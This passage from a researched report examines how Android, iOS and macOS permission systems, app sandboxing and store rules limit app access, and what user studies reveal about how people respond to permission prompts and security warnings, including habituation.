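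The store's own categories were too broad for the comparison, since "Travel and Local" contains both navigation apps and hotel booking. The researchers instead trained a language model on app descriptions and on data about which apps people looked at together, so that it placed apps with similar purposes near each other in a mathematical space. Chess and draughts apps, for example, are close together because their descriptions share words such as "board" and "piece". Each app had between 150 and 200 close neighbours. At first Google warned a developer only if fewer than 1% of its app's neighbours used the permission. In September 2018 it raised that threshold to 3%.

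By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and they removed at least one permission from 59% of those apps. The 59% figure overstates the effect of the warnings, because developers removed only 20% of the permissions that Google had warned about. The other removals were of permissions it had not flagged. Developers removed 65% of the flagged permissions to read the phone's list of accounts but only 7% of those to use the camera, perhaps because they had a use for the camera that their competitors did not.

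Peddinti and colleagues also compared the warned apps with about 12,000 others that had equally unusual permissions but whose developers did not receive the test report. Of these, 45% removed permissions, compared with 59% of the warned apps. The difference of 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the warning's effect than 59%. Warned apps also removed more permissions each, 2.7 on average compared with 1.7.

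Even 14 points may be too high, because Google did not assign the warnings at random. Developers who submit apps for testing may be more careful and more likely to remove unneeded permissions even without a warning. The comparison still controls for changes that affected all apps, including the target-version rule, which took effect during the study.

The message also warned developers that unnecessary permissions "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". Developers who removed a permission may have been following the example of similar apps or trying to avoid losing customers, and the study cannot separate these motives. The same comparison might have been less effective coming from a website with no power over a developer's sales.

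### Text messages and call logs

In October 2018, Google announced that developers could no longer decide for themselves whether apps in its store requested access to text messages and call logs, which are some of the most sensitive data (Google, 2018). In general, only the app a user had chosen for making calls or sending texts could request this access. Developers of other apps had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form explaining why they needed them.

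According to *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019), Google's reviewers considered whether an average user would understand why the app needed the data, how important the feature was, and whether a narrower method would do. For example, an app that confirms a phone number by text can use a function that gives it the confirmation message without access to the rest of the inbox. Developers who submitted the form received an extension to 9 March 2019.

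Some developers lost features that their customers had paid for. XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* reports that Google rejected EasyJoin, whose paid version let people send texts from another device, because reviewers did not consider this the app's core purpose. They rejected Tasker, which automates almost anything a phone can do, for a similar reason. A general-purpose tool cannot easily meet a rule that each permission must serve one main function. Google later added task automation to the exceptions, and Tasker's developer announced in January 2019 that Google had approved the app. XDA objected that Google, rather than the developer or the user, was deciding which features mattered.

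Google (2020) reported that the number of apps with access to this data fell by 98%. No ordinary trend would explain so large a fall in little more than a year, so this is strong evidence that a store's rule can greatly reduce access. The figure does not show how many apps switched to a narrower method, dropped a useful feature or left the store. It also covers only Play, where Google could remove any app that did not comply.

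### Shared storage

Shared storage was harder to restrict because so many apps used it. In 2019, Google planned a restriction for Android 10 called *scoped storage*. An app would have access to its own folders and, with permission, the user's photos, videos and music. It would have to use the system's file chooser for other documents, as many sandboxed Mac apps do.

Developers objected to the work of rewriting their apps and to the loss of features. Android Central's *What is Scoped Storage in Android?* mentions a petition asking Google to reconsider. In *Android Q Scoped Storage*, published during testing, Sharkey and Grubb (2019) promised that apps targeting Android 9 or lower would see no change by default, but said that the next major version would require every app to use scoped storage, regardless of the version it targeted. Google also let apps that targeted Android 10 opt out. Android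 Police (2019) reported in November that the company was considering exceptions for file managers and backup programs.

Android 11, released in 2020, kept exceptions to the new storage limits and weakened Google's promise to enforce them. Google's *Storage updates in Android 11* explains that apps could still opt out unless they targeted Android 11. Google Play raises its minimum target version each year, so any app that still received updates would eventually lose that option. Google also let apps open media files by file path again, which helped developers whose software relied on older code. However, it stopped apps that targeted Android 11 from using the folder chooser to ask the user for access to all of shared storage.

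Apps that needed access to all files could request a permission called "All files access". Android enforced the restriction, and Google decided through its Play policy which apps were exempt. From 5 May 2021, Play required apps that requested the permission to have a permitted use. Android Police's *The Play Store's great scoped storage purge inches closer* (2021) quotes Google's warning that it would remove apps without one. Google's policy lists file managers, backup programs, anti-virus software and document managers among the permitted uses.

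A photo editor's ordinary permission still covered the user's whole collection, so a further rule was needed. Google's *Policy preview* describes a policy, effective from 31 August 2024, that reduced the number of apps allowed to request broad access to photos and videos. Under this policy, apps that need a picture only occasionally should use a system picker instead.

Google (2022) reported that 98% of apps moving to Android 11 or higher had reduced their access to sensitive data and functions. This is weaker evidence than the identical figure for text messages, because an app counts whether it gave up one permission or ten, and because the system itself withdrew storage access once the developer raised the app's target version. Google credits platform protections, policies, collaboration with developers and education, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

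Android 11 also began withdrawing runtime permissions from apps that had gone unused for a long time. The system told the user, who could grant them again later. Google (2020) explained that most people install over 60 apps but regularly use only a third of them. The new default applied at first to apps that targeted Android 11, and a developer with a good reason could ask the user to switch it off. It protected people without requiring them to look through their settings, which XDA had complained they rarely did.

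### When refusal is the starting position

Apple applied a stricter default to advertising. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Before April 2021, an app could read it unless the user had found the setting to prevent this. That month, iOS 14.5 brought in App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to ask permission through Apple's prompt. Until the user agrees, the app receives only zeros in place of the identifier.

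Estimates of how many people agree to be tracked vary widely. Flurry, an analytics company, put the worldwide rate at about 12% in the first weeks and about 25% a year later. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising campaigns, reported 46% in 2022 among people who had seen the prompt.

Much of the variation can come from which users a company counts. Suppose an app has 100 users. Twenty have set their phones to refuse all tracking requests, 30 have not yet reached the screen where the app asks, and 23 of the remaining 50 agree. The opt-in rate is 46% among users who saw the prompt but 23% among all users. Each company also has data only from apps that use its software, and people may trust a shopping app more than a game. Developers choose when to ask and may explain their reasons beforehand. The earliest figures came from people who updated their phones immediately and may have cared more about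 privacy.

By any of these estimates, most people refused tracking, whereas home users with administrator accounts had approved about 90% of Vista's elevation prompts. What people lost by refusing probably explains much of the difference. Refusing an elevation prompt usually stopped a task the user had just started, while Apple does not let apps withhold features from people who refuse tracking.

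The opt-in rates do not measure the effect of the default alone, because Apple introduced it at the same time as the prompt and a ban on other ways of tracking people. The prompt also required people to choose rather than leave a setting as it was. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found about as many tracking libraries in both versions. It also found apps that identified phones by combining other details about the device. Apple could reliably withhold the identifier because the operating system controls it, but its ban on substitutes depended on catching developers who broke it.

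The prompt also raised questions about Apple's power over its competitors. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It found that the way Apple implemented the prompt was neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because other companies' apps often had to ask people for consent twice, once with Apple's prompt and once with their own. The authority did not object to asking for consent in itself.

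### Changes to the gatekeepers' rules since 2025

Since November 2025, Apple's review guidelines have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with other companies' AI systems, and to get users' explicit permission first. A sandbox cannot enforce this rule, because an app that legitimately has the data can send it anywhere its developer chooses.

In December 2025, Apple began allowing other app stores on iPhones in Japan because of a new law, as it had in the European Union in 2024. Apps from those stores still run in the sandbox, and Apple still checks them for malware and other serious problems, but it has less control over the apps' content and business practices.

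In August 2025 Google announced that Android phones with its services would block the installation of apps from developers who had not verified their identity, including apps from outside its Play store. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to extend the requirement worldwide from 2027. Verification identifies the developer without reviewing what the app does. Hobbyists and independent app stores objected, and in November 2025 Google said it would let experienced users install unverified apps after warning them of the risks.

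## macOS: sandboxing an existing platform

Apple isolated every third-party iPhone app from the start, but Mac users already owned software that relied on access to any file the user could open. Apple added a sandbox to the Mac in 2007 and for four years used it almost exclusively for its own system processes, as Blochberger and colleagues recount. In 2011 it released the App Sandbox for other developers and announced that apps in its new Mac App Store would have to use it. Developers could still sell programs without the sandbox from their own websites.

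### How a text editor opens one file

Suppose a developer puts a text editor in the sandbox. With no entitlements, it can use its own container but cannot open a letter in the user's Documents folder. The developer adds the entitlement `com.apple.security.files.user-selected.read-write`, which lets an app read and change files that the user selects in an Open or Save dialog. The editor still can't open the letter until the user selects it.

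The user then chooses Open from the File menu and browses the folder in the system's file chooser, but the editor can't see the files listed there. When the user picks the letter, macOS extends the editor's sandbox to include that file and gives the editor its location. The editor can read the letter and save changes to it, but it still can't open the tax return in the same folder. Dragging the letter onto the editor's icon has the same effect.

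Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* describes the files an app may access as those the user "indicates direct intent to use", and picking a file is good evidence of that intent. People can approve an elevation prompt without understanding it, but if they pick a file without thinking, they open the wrong document and usually notice.

The permission can still be wider than the user realises. Picking a folder gives the app access to nearly everything inside it, including nested folders. A text editor could also upload the letter if it had the entitlement to connect to other computers. Blochberger and colleagues found this entitlement in 65% of sandboxed apps in the Mac App Store.

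### Two postponements

Apple first told developers that the Mac App Store sandboxing requirement would begin in November 2011. Early that month it moved the date to 1 March 2012, as MacRumors reported in *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms* (2011). In February it moved the date again, to 1 June.

The second delay gave developers time to fix a serious flaw. In the original sandbox, an app generally lost access to the user's files when it quit. A program that monitored twenty project folders would have had to ask for all twenty again each time it was reopened. Mac OS X 10.7.3 introduced *security-scoped bookmarks*, which saved the user's choices so that an app could return to the same files later. Apple had documented them only a few days before it announced the delay, according to the Mac developer Michael Tsai's *Sandbox Deadline* (2012).

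Apple also let apps already in the store stay there without a sandbox and receive bug fixes, but new or significantly updated apps had to be sandboxed.

### What the sandbox broke

Atlassian stopped updating the store version of SourceTree, a program for managing versions of source code. Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2012) describes the problems that sandboxing would have caused. Users could no longer have typed or pasted a folder's location, because only the file chooser or a drag could grant access. SourceTree normally found the keys and settings that programmers had already set up for other tools, but the sandbox would have given it a container in place of the user's home folder, so users would have had to import them. It also could not have opened a project in Terminal without a "temporary exception", a kind of entitlement that Apple had said it would eventually withdraw.

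Atlassian supported sandboxing in principle but complained that Apple had designed the sandbox for apps that open one document at a time, and that rival programs outside the store would now work better than SourceTree. It had been reporting such problems to Apple since mid-2011, and Apple had fixed only a couple.

Other developers had features that could not easily work in any version of the sandbox. TextExpander replaces abbreviations with longer text as people type, so it must observe keystrokes in every program. Version 4 therefore left the store in June 2012 (*TextExpander 4 Leaves Mac App Store*, 2012). The developer of TextSoap, which reformats text, stayed by removing features that worked with other programs. He planned to restore them through a separate helper app, but admitted that this "sort of defeats the purpose" (MacRumors, *Apple's Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Gaining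 Renewed Scrutiny as Deadline Approaches*, 2012). In 2014 Panic spent so long trying to sandbox its web-development program Coda that it gave up and released version 2.5 only from its website (Gruber, 2014).

An established company could earn more by leaving the Mac App Store. Panic reported that after leaving, it sold slightly fewer copies of Coda but earned about 44% more from it. Apple no longer took its 30% commission, though Coda had also returned to its full price of $99. Panic warned that an unknown developer would have found the decision much harder. Rogue Amoeba's audio recorder Piezo, whose price didn't change, also earned more in the year after it left, according to Daring Fireball's *Piezo Generates More Money After Leaving the Mac App Store* (2017). Both companies chose to publicise these successes, which don't show what happened to less popular apps.

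The developer Marco Arment predicted this problem in *The Mac App Store's future of irrelevance* (2012). He argued that Apple usually told developers to comply or leave, but that on the Mac leaving was often the better option. He expected customers who lost apps they had bought to stop trusting the store, which would give developers even less reason to stay. The store did not decline that far. MacRumors (2016) covered a survey of 670 Mac developers by the software company MacPaw, in which 23% sold only through the store, 35% only outside it and 42% both ways. Apple World Today adds that more than 20% had tried the store and left. Only 6% cited sandboxing, although it is unclear whether that is 6% of everyone surveyed or of those who left. Many developers had other complaints, such as the commission and the lack of paid upgrades, so not every departure is evidence against the sandbox.

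### Who made a program, and what it can do

Apple developed separate protections for software from outside the store. *Gatekeeper*, introduced in 2012, checks a downloaded app before it runs. By default it accepted apps from the store and from "identified developers", who had registered with Apple and signed their software with a certificate it issued. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* explains that users could override Gatekeeper by holding the Control key while clicking the app. Apple removed that shortcut in 2024, so users now must approve such an app in the system settings.

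*Notarization* adds an automatic malware scan. The developer sends the finished app to Apple, which issues a ticket if the scan finds nothing. Apple introduced this in 2018, and Gatekeeper has required it by default since macOS Catalina in 2019. Since macOS Ventura in 2022, Gatekeeper has repeated its check every time an app starts, which makes it harder to alter an app after its first launch, as Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova note in *R+R*.

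A valid signature identifies who made an app, and a ticket shows that Apple's scan found no malware in it. An app with both can still read the user's files. Criminals also obtain certificates, and *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of a large collection of Mac malware, examines certificate abuse among other behaviours. Apple can revoke a certificate, but only after someone discovers the malware.

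Two other protections limit what a program can do, whoever made it. The *hardened runtime*, which Apple requires for notarization, stops an app from running unsigned code or loading other developers' code unless it has an entitlement to do so. This makes it harder for an attacker to hijack a trusted app. *System Integrity Protection*, introduced in 2015, stops all programs, including those with administrator rights, from changing protected parts of macOS. To turn it off, the owner has to restart the Mac in recovery mode. An approved program on a Mac therefore has less power over the system than an elevated program on Windows, but neither protection stops a text editor from accessing the user's letters.

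| Protection | What it checks about a program's origin | What it stops the program from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The developer's signature and Apple's ticket | Nothing, once the program runs |
| Notarization | The result of Apple's malware scan | Nothing directly, but it requires the hardened runtime |
| Hardened runtime | Nothing | Running unsigned code or loading other developers' code |
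| System Integrity Protection | Nothing | Changing protected system files |
| Privacy prompts | Nothing | Using the camera, certain folders or the screen's contents without permission |
| App Sandbox | Nothing | Reaching most things outside its container without an entitlement or the user's choice |

### Prompts for apps with no sandbox

Apple began asking Mac users for consent in 2012, before apps could access their contacts. In macOS Mojave (2018), it extended the prompts to the camera, the microphone and other private data, and applied them to apps without a sandbox too. macOS shut down an app built for Mojave if it tried to use this data and its developer had not written a reason for the request. An app with the hardened runtime also needs an entitlement for some of these resources. If the developer has not declared the camera entitlement, for example, macOS doesn't show the prompt, so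 a user cannot be tricked into agreeing.

Catalina added prompts for screen recording and for access to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. A text editor downloaded from a website now needed the user's permission to read through the Documents folder, but it could open a file the user picked in the file chooser without a further prompt. macOS Sonoma (2023) also protected the containers of sandboxed apps. An unsandboxed app needs the user's approval to read another app's container, but according to Apple, one approval covers every app's container until the unsandboxed app quits.

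These prompts brought some least privilege to software from outside Apple's store, but they protect only a list of specific places. An unsandboxed app can still read a folder of source code that a programmer keeps directly in the home folder, or the keys the programmer uses to log in to other computers, without triggering a prompt. macOS also treats commands that a user runs in Terminal as part of Terminal, so a user who gives Terminal access to the whole disk, perhaps to make one backup script work, also gives it to every later command run there.

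### Asking again about the screen

In summer 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia asked users every week whether they still wanted to let an app record the screen. Developers of screenshot and remote-control tools objected, and Apple made the prompts monthly before releasing Sequoia that September. Someone with four such apps would have answered about 200 prompts a year under the weekly schedule and about 50 under the monthly one.

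Apple had reason to treat this permission differently, because a program that can record the screen can see messages, bank details and anything else on display, even if they come from sandboxed apps. The user may also have granted the permission years ago and forgotten about it, or someone else with access to the Mac may have granted it. Apple offered developers an alternative similar to the file chooser. The user selects a window or screen in a system panel, and the app receives only that. Apps that used the panel did not trigger the repeated prompts.

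The panel worked better for video calls than for tools that take a screenshot at the press of a key. Developers of such tools argued that their customers had already made an informed choice and that more prompts would teach them to click without reading. This decline in attention to a repeated prompt is called *habituation*. Apple partly accepted the argument. In macOS 15.1, released that October, it reduced the prompts for apps people used regularly and let organisations turn the prompts off on Macs they managed.

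### How much software the store rule reached

Two groups of researchers have counted sandboxed Mac apps. Blochberger and colleagues downloaded every free app they could find in Germany's Mac App Store between November 2017 and September 2018, and thousands more from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They started each app, waited about 30 seconds and queried the operating system to see whether the app was sandboxed. Pastukhova and colleagues, who work at MacPaw, repeated the test about five years later and added apps from GitHub and the software catalogue Homebrew.

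| Where the apps came from | Sandboxed, Blochberger and colleagues | Sandboxed, Pastukhova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 7,825 of 8,366 (94%) | 4,275 of 4,314 (99%) |
| MacUpdate | 511 of 4,672 (11%) | 147 of 564 (26%) |
| GitHub and Homebrew | Not counted | 313 of 1,757 (18%) |

Almost all the unsandboxed store apps in the first count dated from before the 2012 deadline. Six newer ones ran outside the sandbox because of a bug. Their entitlement files began with an invisible marker for the text's encoding, which macOS misread, so it started the apps without any restrictions. Apple fixed the bug in 2018.

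Apps in the store might have differed from those outside it in ways unrelated to the rule, so Blochberger and colleagues' best evidence comes from the 173 apps they found in both the store and MacUpdate. In the store, 147 of these were sandboxed, but 94 of those 147 had no sandbox in the MacUpdate version. Most developers who had sandboxed an app for the store therefore distributed it without a sandbox where they could. Some of the MacUpdate versions may have been older, and others may have had features that the sandbox would have blocked. In either case, developers sandboxed the store version because Apple required it.

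Apple's programming tool, Xcode, also turns the sandbox on by default in new projects. This evidently did little to increase sandboxing outside the store, where developers could turn it off, although some of the apps were older than the default or were built with other tools. Voluntary use is rare elsewhere too. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) found that under 1% of packages in each open-source operating system it studied called sandboxing functions directly, though other packages relied on ones that did.

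Pastukhova and colleagues suggest that the rise in sandboxed apps on MacUpdate, from 11% to 26%, could mean the store's rule had changed developers' habits elsewhere. The evidence is weak, because they got usable results for only 564 of the 2,239 MacUpdate apps they selected, and those 564 may have differed from the apps in the first count. About three-quarters of the MacUpdate apps in the later count still had no sandbox, although Blochberger and colleagues had expected compulsory notarization to change the results outside the store drastically. Notarization requires the hardened runtime but not the sandbox.

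The 99% inside the store also overstates what Apple achieved, because some of the programs that needed the most access had left, which raised the percentage without confining them. The apps that stayed mostly had sensible entitlements. Nearly 60% of weather apps could use the user's location, games had the fewest entitlements, and Blochberger and colleagues found nothing suspicious when they inspected the apps with the most. However, unlike Felt and colleagues in their Android study, they did not test whether apps used what they had declared. Developers also added entitlements between versions more than twice as often as they removed them.

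A sandboxed app can also have almost as much access as an unsandboxed one. The text editor BBEdit left the store in 2014 and returned in 2019, after Apple had changed macOS. According to *BBEdit 12.6 to Return to the Mac App Store* (2019), the new version was sandboxed, but on first launch it asked the user for the same file access an unsandboxed version would have. If the user agreed, it saved a bookmark covering every disk on the Mac. Its makers explained that many features would fail without this access. Tsai, who trusted BBEdit and had used it for almost 25 years, still called this kind of sandboxing "security theater" and pointed out that users could not see which apps kept access to which folders. A survey of entitlements would count BBEdit as a sandboxed app that opens the files its user selects.

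Apple still decides some of these cases one by one. The developer of Cascable Studio, a program for photographers, wanted it to save pictures into whichever folder the user had open. *Journey to Cascable Studio* (ikennd.ac, 2024) describes his long dispute with Apple's reviewers, who never told him exactly what they objected to.

In 2026, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* still require Mac apps in the store to be "appropriately sandboxed" and forbid them to request root privileges. The exception for older apps also survives. Apple's system rejected TilesWM, an app that arranges windows on the screen, when its developer submitted it without a sandbox. With the sandbox on, the app could resize only its own window. The developer complained in *Unable to submit my macOS window-manager app* that established rivals were in the store without a sandbox. An Apple engineer replied that apps first published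 before the requirement might not be sandboxed. He added that the functions a window manager needs do not work inside the sandbox, and that he saw no option except to distribute the app directly.

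## Experiments and field studies of people answering prompts

Apple cut back its screen-recording prompts after developers argued that repetition would teach people to click without reading. By then, researchers had been studying responses to prompts and warnings for more than a decade. Their results range from a permission list that five in six people ignored to browser warnings that people heeded more than nine times in ten.

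### Elevation prompts in the laboratory

Motiee, in *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*, observed and interviewed 45 people who used Windows Vista or Windows 7. All of them worked from administrator accounts, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of an ordinary account or the risks of an administrator one. They knew only that ordinary accounts restricted them. 69% of the participants did not use and respond to UAC prompts correctly.

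That figure covers both using the prompts and answering them, so it isn't the share of people who would let malware through. With only 45 participants, the true figure could be between about 55% and 80%, even if they had been a random selection of Windows users. Everyone in the study could elevate by clicking Yes, so the results don't show how people behave when they have to get someone else's password.

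In Microsoft's laboratory, 83% of participants could explain the redesigned prompts, compared with 13% for Vista's. According to Fathi, people also liked the new prompts because they highlighted verified publishers, gave the file's origin and asked "a meaningful question". Microsoft did not publish the number of participants or say whether the same people saw both designs.

Motiee then showed 48 people thirteen kinds of information that a UAC prompt might contain. The participants found six the most understandable and useful: the program's name, origin, description and digital certificate, the changes it would make, and the result of a virus scan. Motiee recommended showing only some of these, depending on the situation, partly so that the prompt would not always look the same. People chose much the same information in both laboratories, but neither result shows that they would use it when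 a prompt interrupted other work.

### Who read Android's list

*Android Permissions* reports two studies that Felt, Ha and colleagues ran in 2011, when Android still showed an app's whole list of permissions at installation. For the first, they surveyed 308 people who had tapped an advertisement inside an app, and gave them a free song for answering. For the second, they met 25 people in a coffee shop and asked them to install a shopping-coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security.

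In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge looked at the permissions. Ten more knew about the permission list but ignored it, and the other ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read it. One participant used to worry about apps that requested her location, but stopped because so many did. About 90% of apps displayed at least one permission.

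Reading the permission list did not always help. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Android's large category headings misled many people. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

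The researchers also asked the coffee-shop participants whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One of those who got it wrong had written some Android software. He saw no permission for sending texts on the app's list, but he didn't know whether Android had one, so he assumed another permission covered it. To work out what an app cannot do, a user would have needed to know all of Android's more than 100 permissions.

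A minority did act on the permission list. In the survey, 57% said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the coffee-shop participants could describe a time they had done so. People probably overstate their caution in surveys, so the lower figure is more reliable. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority might protect other users by writing reviews, since 24% of participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports.

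With only 24 people, the share who looked could be anything from 5% to 37%, although the survey result makes a figure near 17% more credible. Neither study can tell whether people skipped the permissions because they weren't paying attention or because they felt they had no choice. They could refuse a permission only by giving up the app, so someone who had already decided to install it had little reason to read further.

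### Accesses that people did not see

Android 6.0 replaced the install-time permission list with a prompt during use, but each app needed to ask only once for a permission. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) tested how well one answer would suit an app's later requests. They lent 36 people modified phones to use as their main phones for a week and logged every permission check. The phones recorded 27 million checks, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases, the person had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Android displayed its location icon for only 0.04% of requests for location data, because apps mostly used methods that did not trigger it.

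The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app requested one of twelve sensitive permissions, such as location or text messages. At the end of the week, the participants looked through their screenshots, learned what the app had requested and said whether they would have blocked it. They wanted to block 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people wanted to block at least one. Their most common reason was that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. They wanted to block 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise knew were running, and 43% from apps in the background.

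When the researchers asked a participant twice about the same app and permission, the two answers agreed only 51% of the time. When the app was also equally visible on both occasions, they agreed 84% of the time. This is a problem for any system that asks once and remembers the answer. Someone who lets a map app use their location while they are looking at the map hasn't necessarily agreed to let it follow them all day.

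Asking every time would have produced a prompt roughly every 20 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed asking once for visible use and once for background use, and only when the app would actually obtain the data. Under this scheme, their participants would have seen about 29 prompts in the first week, and presumably far fewer after that.

The participants were judging past events, with time to think and no consequences, whereas blocking a real request might have stopped an app from working. They also misjudged what apps were doing, and had correctly guessed from the screenshot only 24% of the requests they wanted to block. In a longer follow-up, 131 people answered on their phones when the accesses happened, over an average of 32 days, and wanted to block 60% of those accesses. Hindsight therefore doesn't explain the objections, although the people and apps differed between the two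 studies.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Chrome and Firefox telemetry to study 25.4 million full-page warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Malware warnings appear before websites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings appear before fake sites that try to steal passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the real site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has only made a mistake, such as letting a certificate expire.

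| Warning | Firefox users who clicked past it | Chrome users who clicked past it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

The malware and phishing warnings came from a list that was almost always right, so leaving was nearly always the correct response, and most people left. This contradicted a common view among security researchers that people ignore warnings, which Akhawe and Felt illustrate with Felten and McGraw's joke that people will always choose dancing pigs over security.

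The gap between 33% and 70% suggests that a warning's design matters a great deal, but the browsers differed in other ways too. Firefox saved an exception when someone accepted a faulty site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose a person turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would show two warnings, one of them ignored, for a rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten, nine ignored, for 90%. Chrome also did not let anyone past SSL errors on certain important sites, where people would probably have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

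Making a warning harder to dismiss did little to stop people. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. They seem to have decided once to proceed and then made whatever clicks were needed.

Google later tested design more directly in a Chrome field experiment. A new SSL warning that used visual cues to steer people towards leaving increased the share who left by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it in Chrome 37, the share rose from 37% to 62%. Google had also hoped that people would understand the new warning better, but it failed to achieve this. A designer can apparently get people to make the safer choice even if they don't understand the warning, but this works only when the designer knows in advance which choice is safer.

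The telemetry shows signs of both attention and haste. Chrome users clicked past 82% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer but 57% of those about an expired one, so some of them must have noticed the difference. In Firefox, 21% of those who opened the last dialog unticked the box to save their decision permanently. But almost half of the people who clicked past Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds.

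People with more technical skill may be less cautious. Firefox users on Linux clicked past 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows, although Linux offers no protection against typing a password into a fake site. People who used Chrome's daily test version clicked past 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% for the ordinary version. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt inferred skill from people's choice of software rather than measuring it.

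Their data came only from people who had agreed to share it, and it didn't show which SSL warnings were false alarms. The Firefox SSL figure rests on fewer than 11,000 warnings, all in test versions. But people were using their own computers for their own purposes, which is a large advantage over laboratory studies. Earlier laboratory studies of a very similar Firefox warning had found that 55% to 80% of participants clicked past it. In one of them, 46% of participants said they did so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, with an Internet Explorer warning, 36% of the people using their own bank passwords clicked past it, compared with 53% of all participants. Motiee's 69% may be too high for the same reason.

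### What repetition does to attention

To isolate habituation, researchers have to control how often people see a warning, which is easier in a laboratory. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reviews several such experiments. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In their later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

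Other researchers looked for habituation in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply when people saw the same images again, and that it fell more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that people tune out warnings because of how the brain works, and that laziness has little to do with it. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) tested warnings that changed their appearance. Its abstract, which Schneier (2015) reprinted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reports a "dramatic drop" in visual processing after only the second exposure.

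A single session can't show whether attention returns after a rest. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people, aged 19 to 29, at the same time each day for five days. Each day the participants saw 160 images of warnings and 100 of ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how serious each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others rotated among four versions: one had a symbol, one had a red background, one jiggled and one grew larger. An eye tracker counted how many times participants' eyes came to rest on each image.

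That number fell from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by less than it had fallen. Attention fell more slowly for the changing warnings. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) take the five-day pattern as support for the earlier single-session studies, which had found the same thing.

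Participants in the brain-scan study had nothing at risk, and they saw 160 warnings in half an hour, which few people do in ordinary use. Reduced brain activity also doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision, since a person may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on mobile devices and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. Even so, people heeded the warnings much less often by the end. Those who saw changing warnings also became less careful, but more slowly. BYU News (2018), from the researchers' university, reported a 20% improvement with the changing warnings.

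### Fewer and quieter prompts

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation but leaves the number of interruptions the same. Google tried to reduce the interruptions from websites asking Chrome users for permission to send notifications. By its count, these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts, and people granted only 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android phones.

In February 2020, Chrome 80 introduced a quieter request for permission to send notifications, a small message at the edge of the window that people could ignore. Chrome switched to it automatically for people who repeatedly refused notifications, and on websites where almost everyone refused. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues at Google describe a trial of the design in *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (2021). They randomly assigned the old or the new design and collected data on more than 100 million prompts from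 over 40 million people. With the quieter design, people dismissed or refused up to 30% fewer requests, while the share they granted fell by less than 5%.

Random assignment on this scale makes it very likely that the design caused the change. Google could make Chrome's request easy to miss because a person who overlooks it misses only the notifications. Windows can't do the same with an elevation prompt, which holds up a task the user wants to finish. Bilogrevic and colleagues also didn't test whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

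Felt and colleagues had suggested avoiding some dialogs by building the permission into something the user does anyway, which is how the Mac's file chooser works. This covers only access that follows directly from what the user has just done, so it would not have helped with most of the accesses that Wijesekera and colleagues recorded.

### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Home users with administrator accounts approved about 90% of Vista's prompts, and Claude Code's users approve 97%. Akhawe and Felt point out that someone who clicks past a warning may have ignored it or may have decided, correctly, that it was a false alarm. High approval rates therefore don't prove that nobody reads prompts, though people often cite them as proof.

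When dangerous requests are rare, a person's overall approval rate is a poor measure of how well prompts protect them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99.9% of them all. Someone who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher, even though the prompts give that person no protection.

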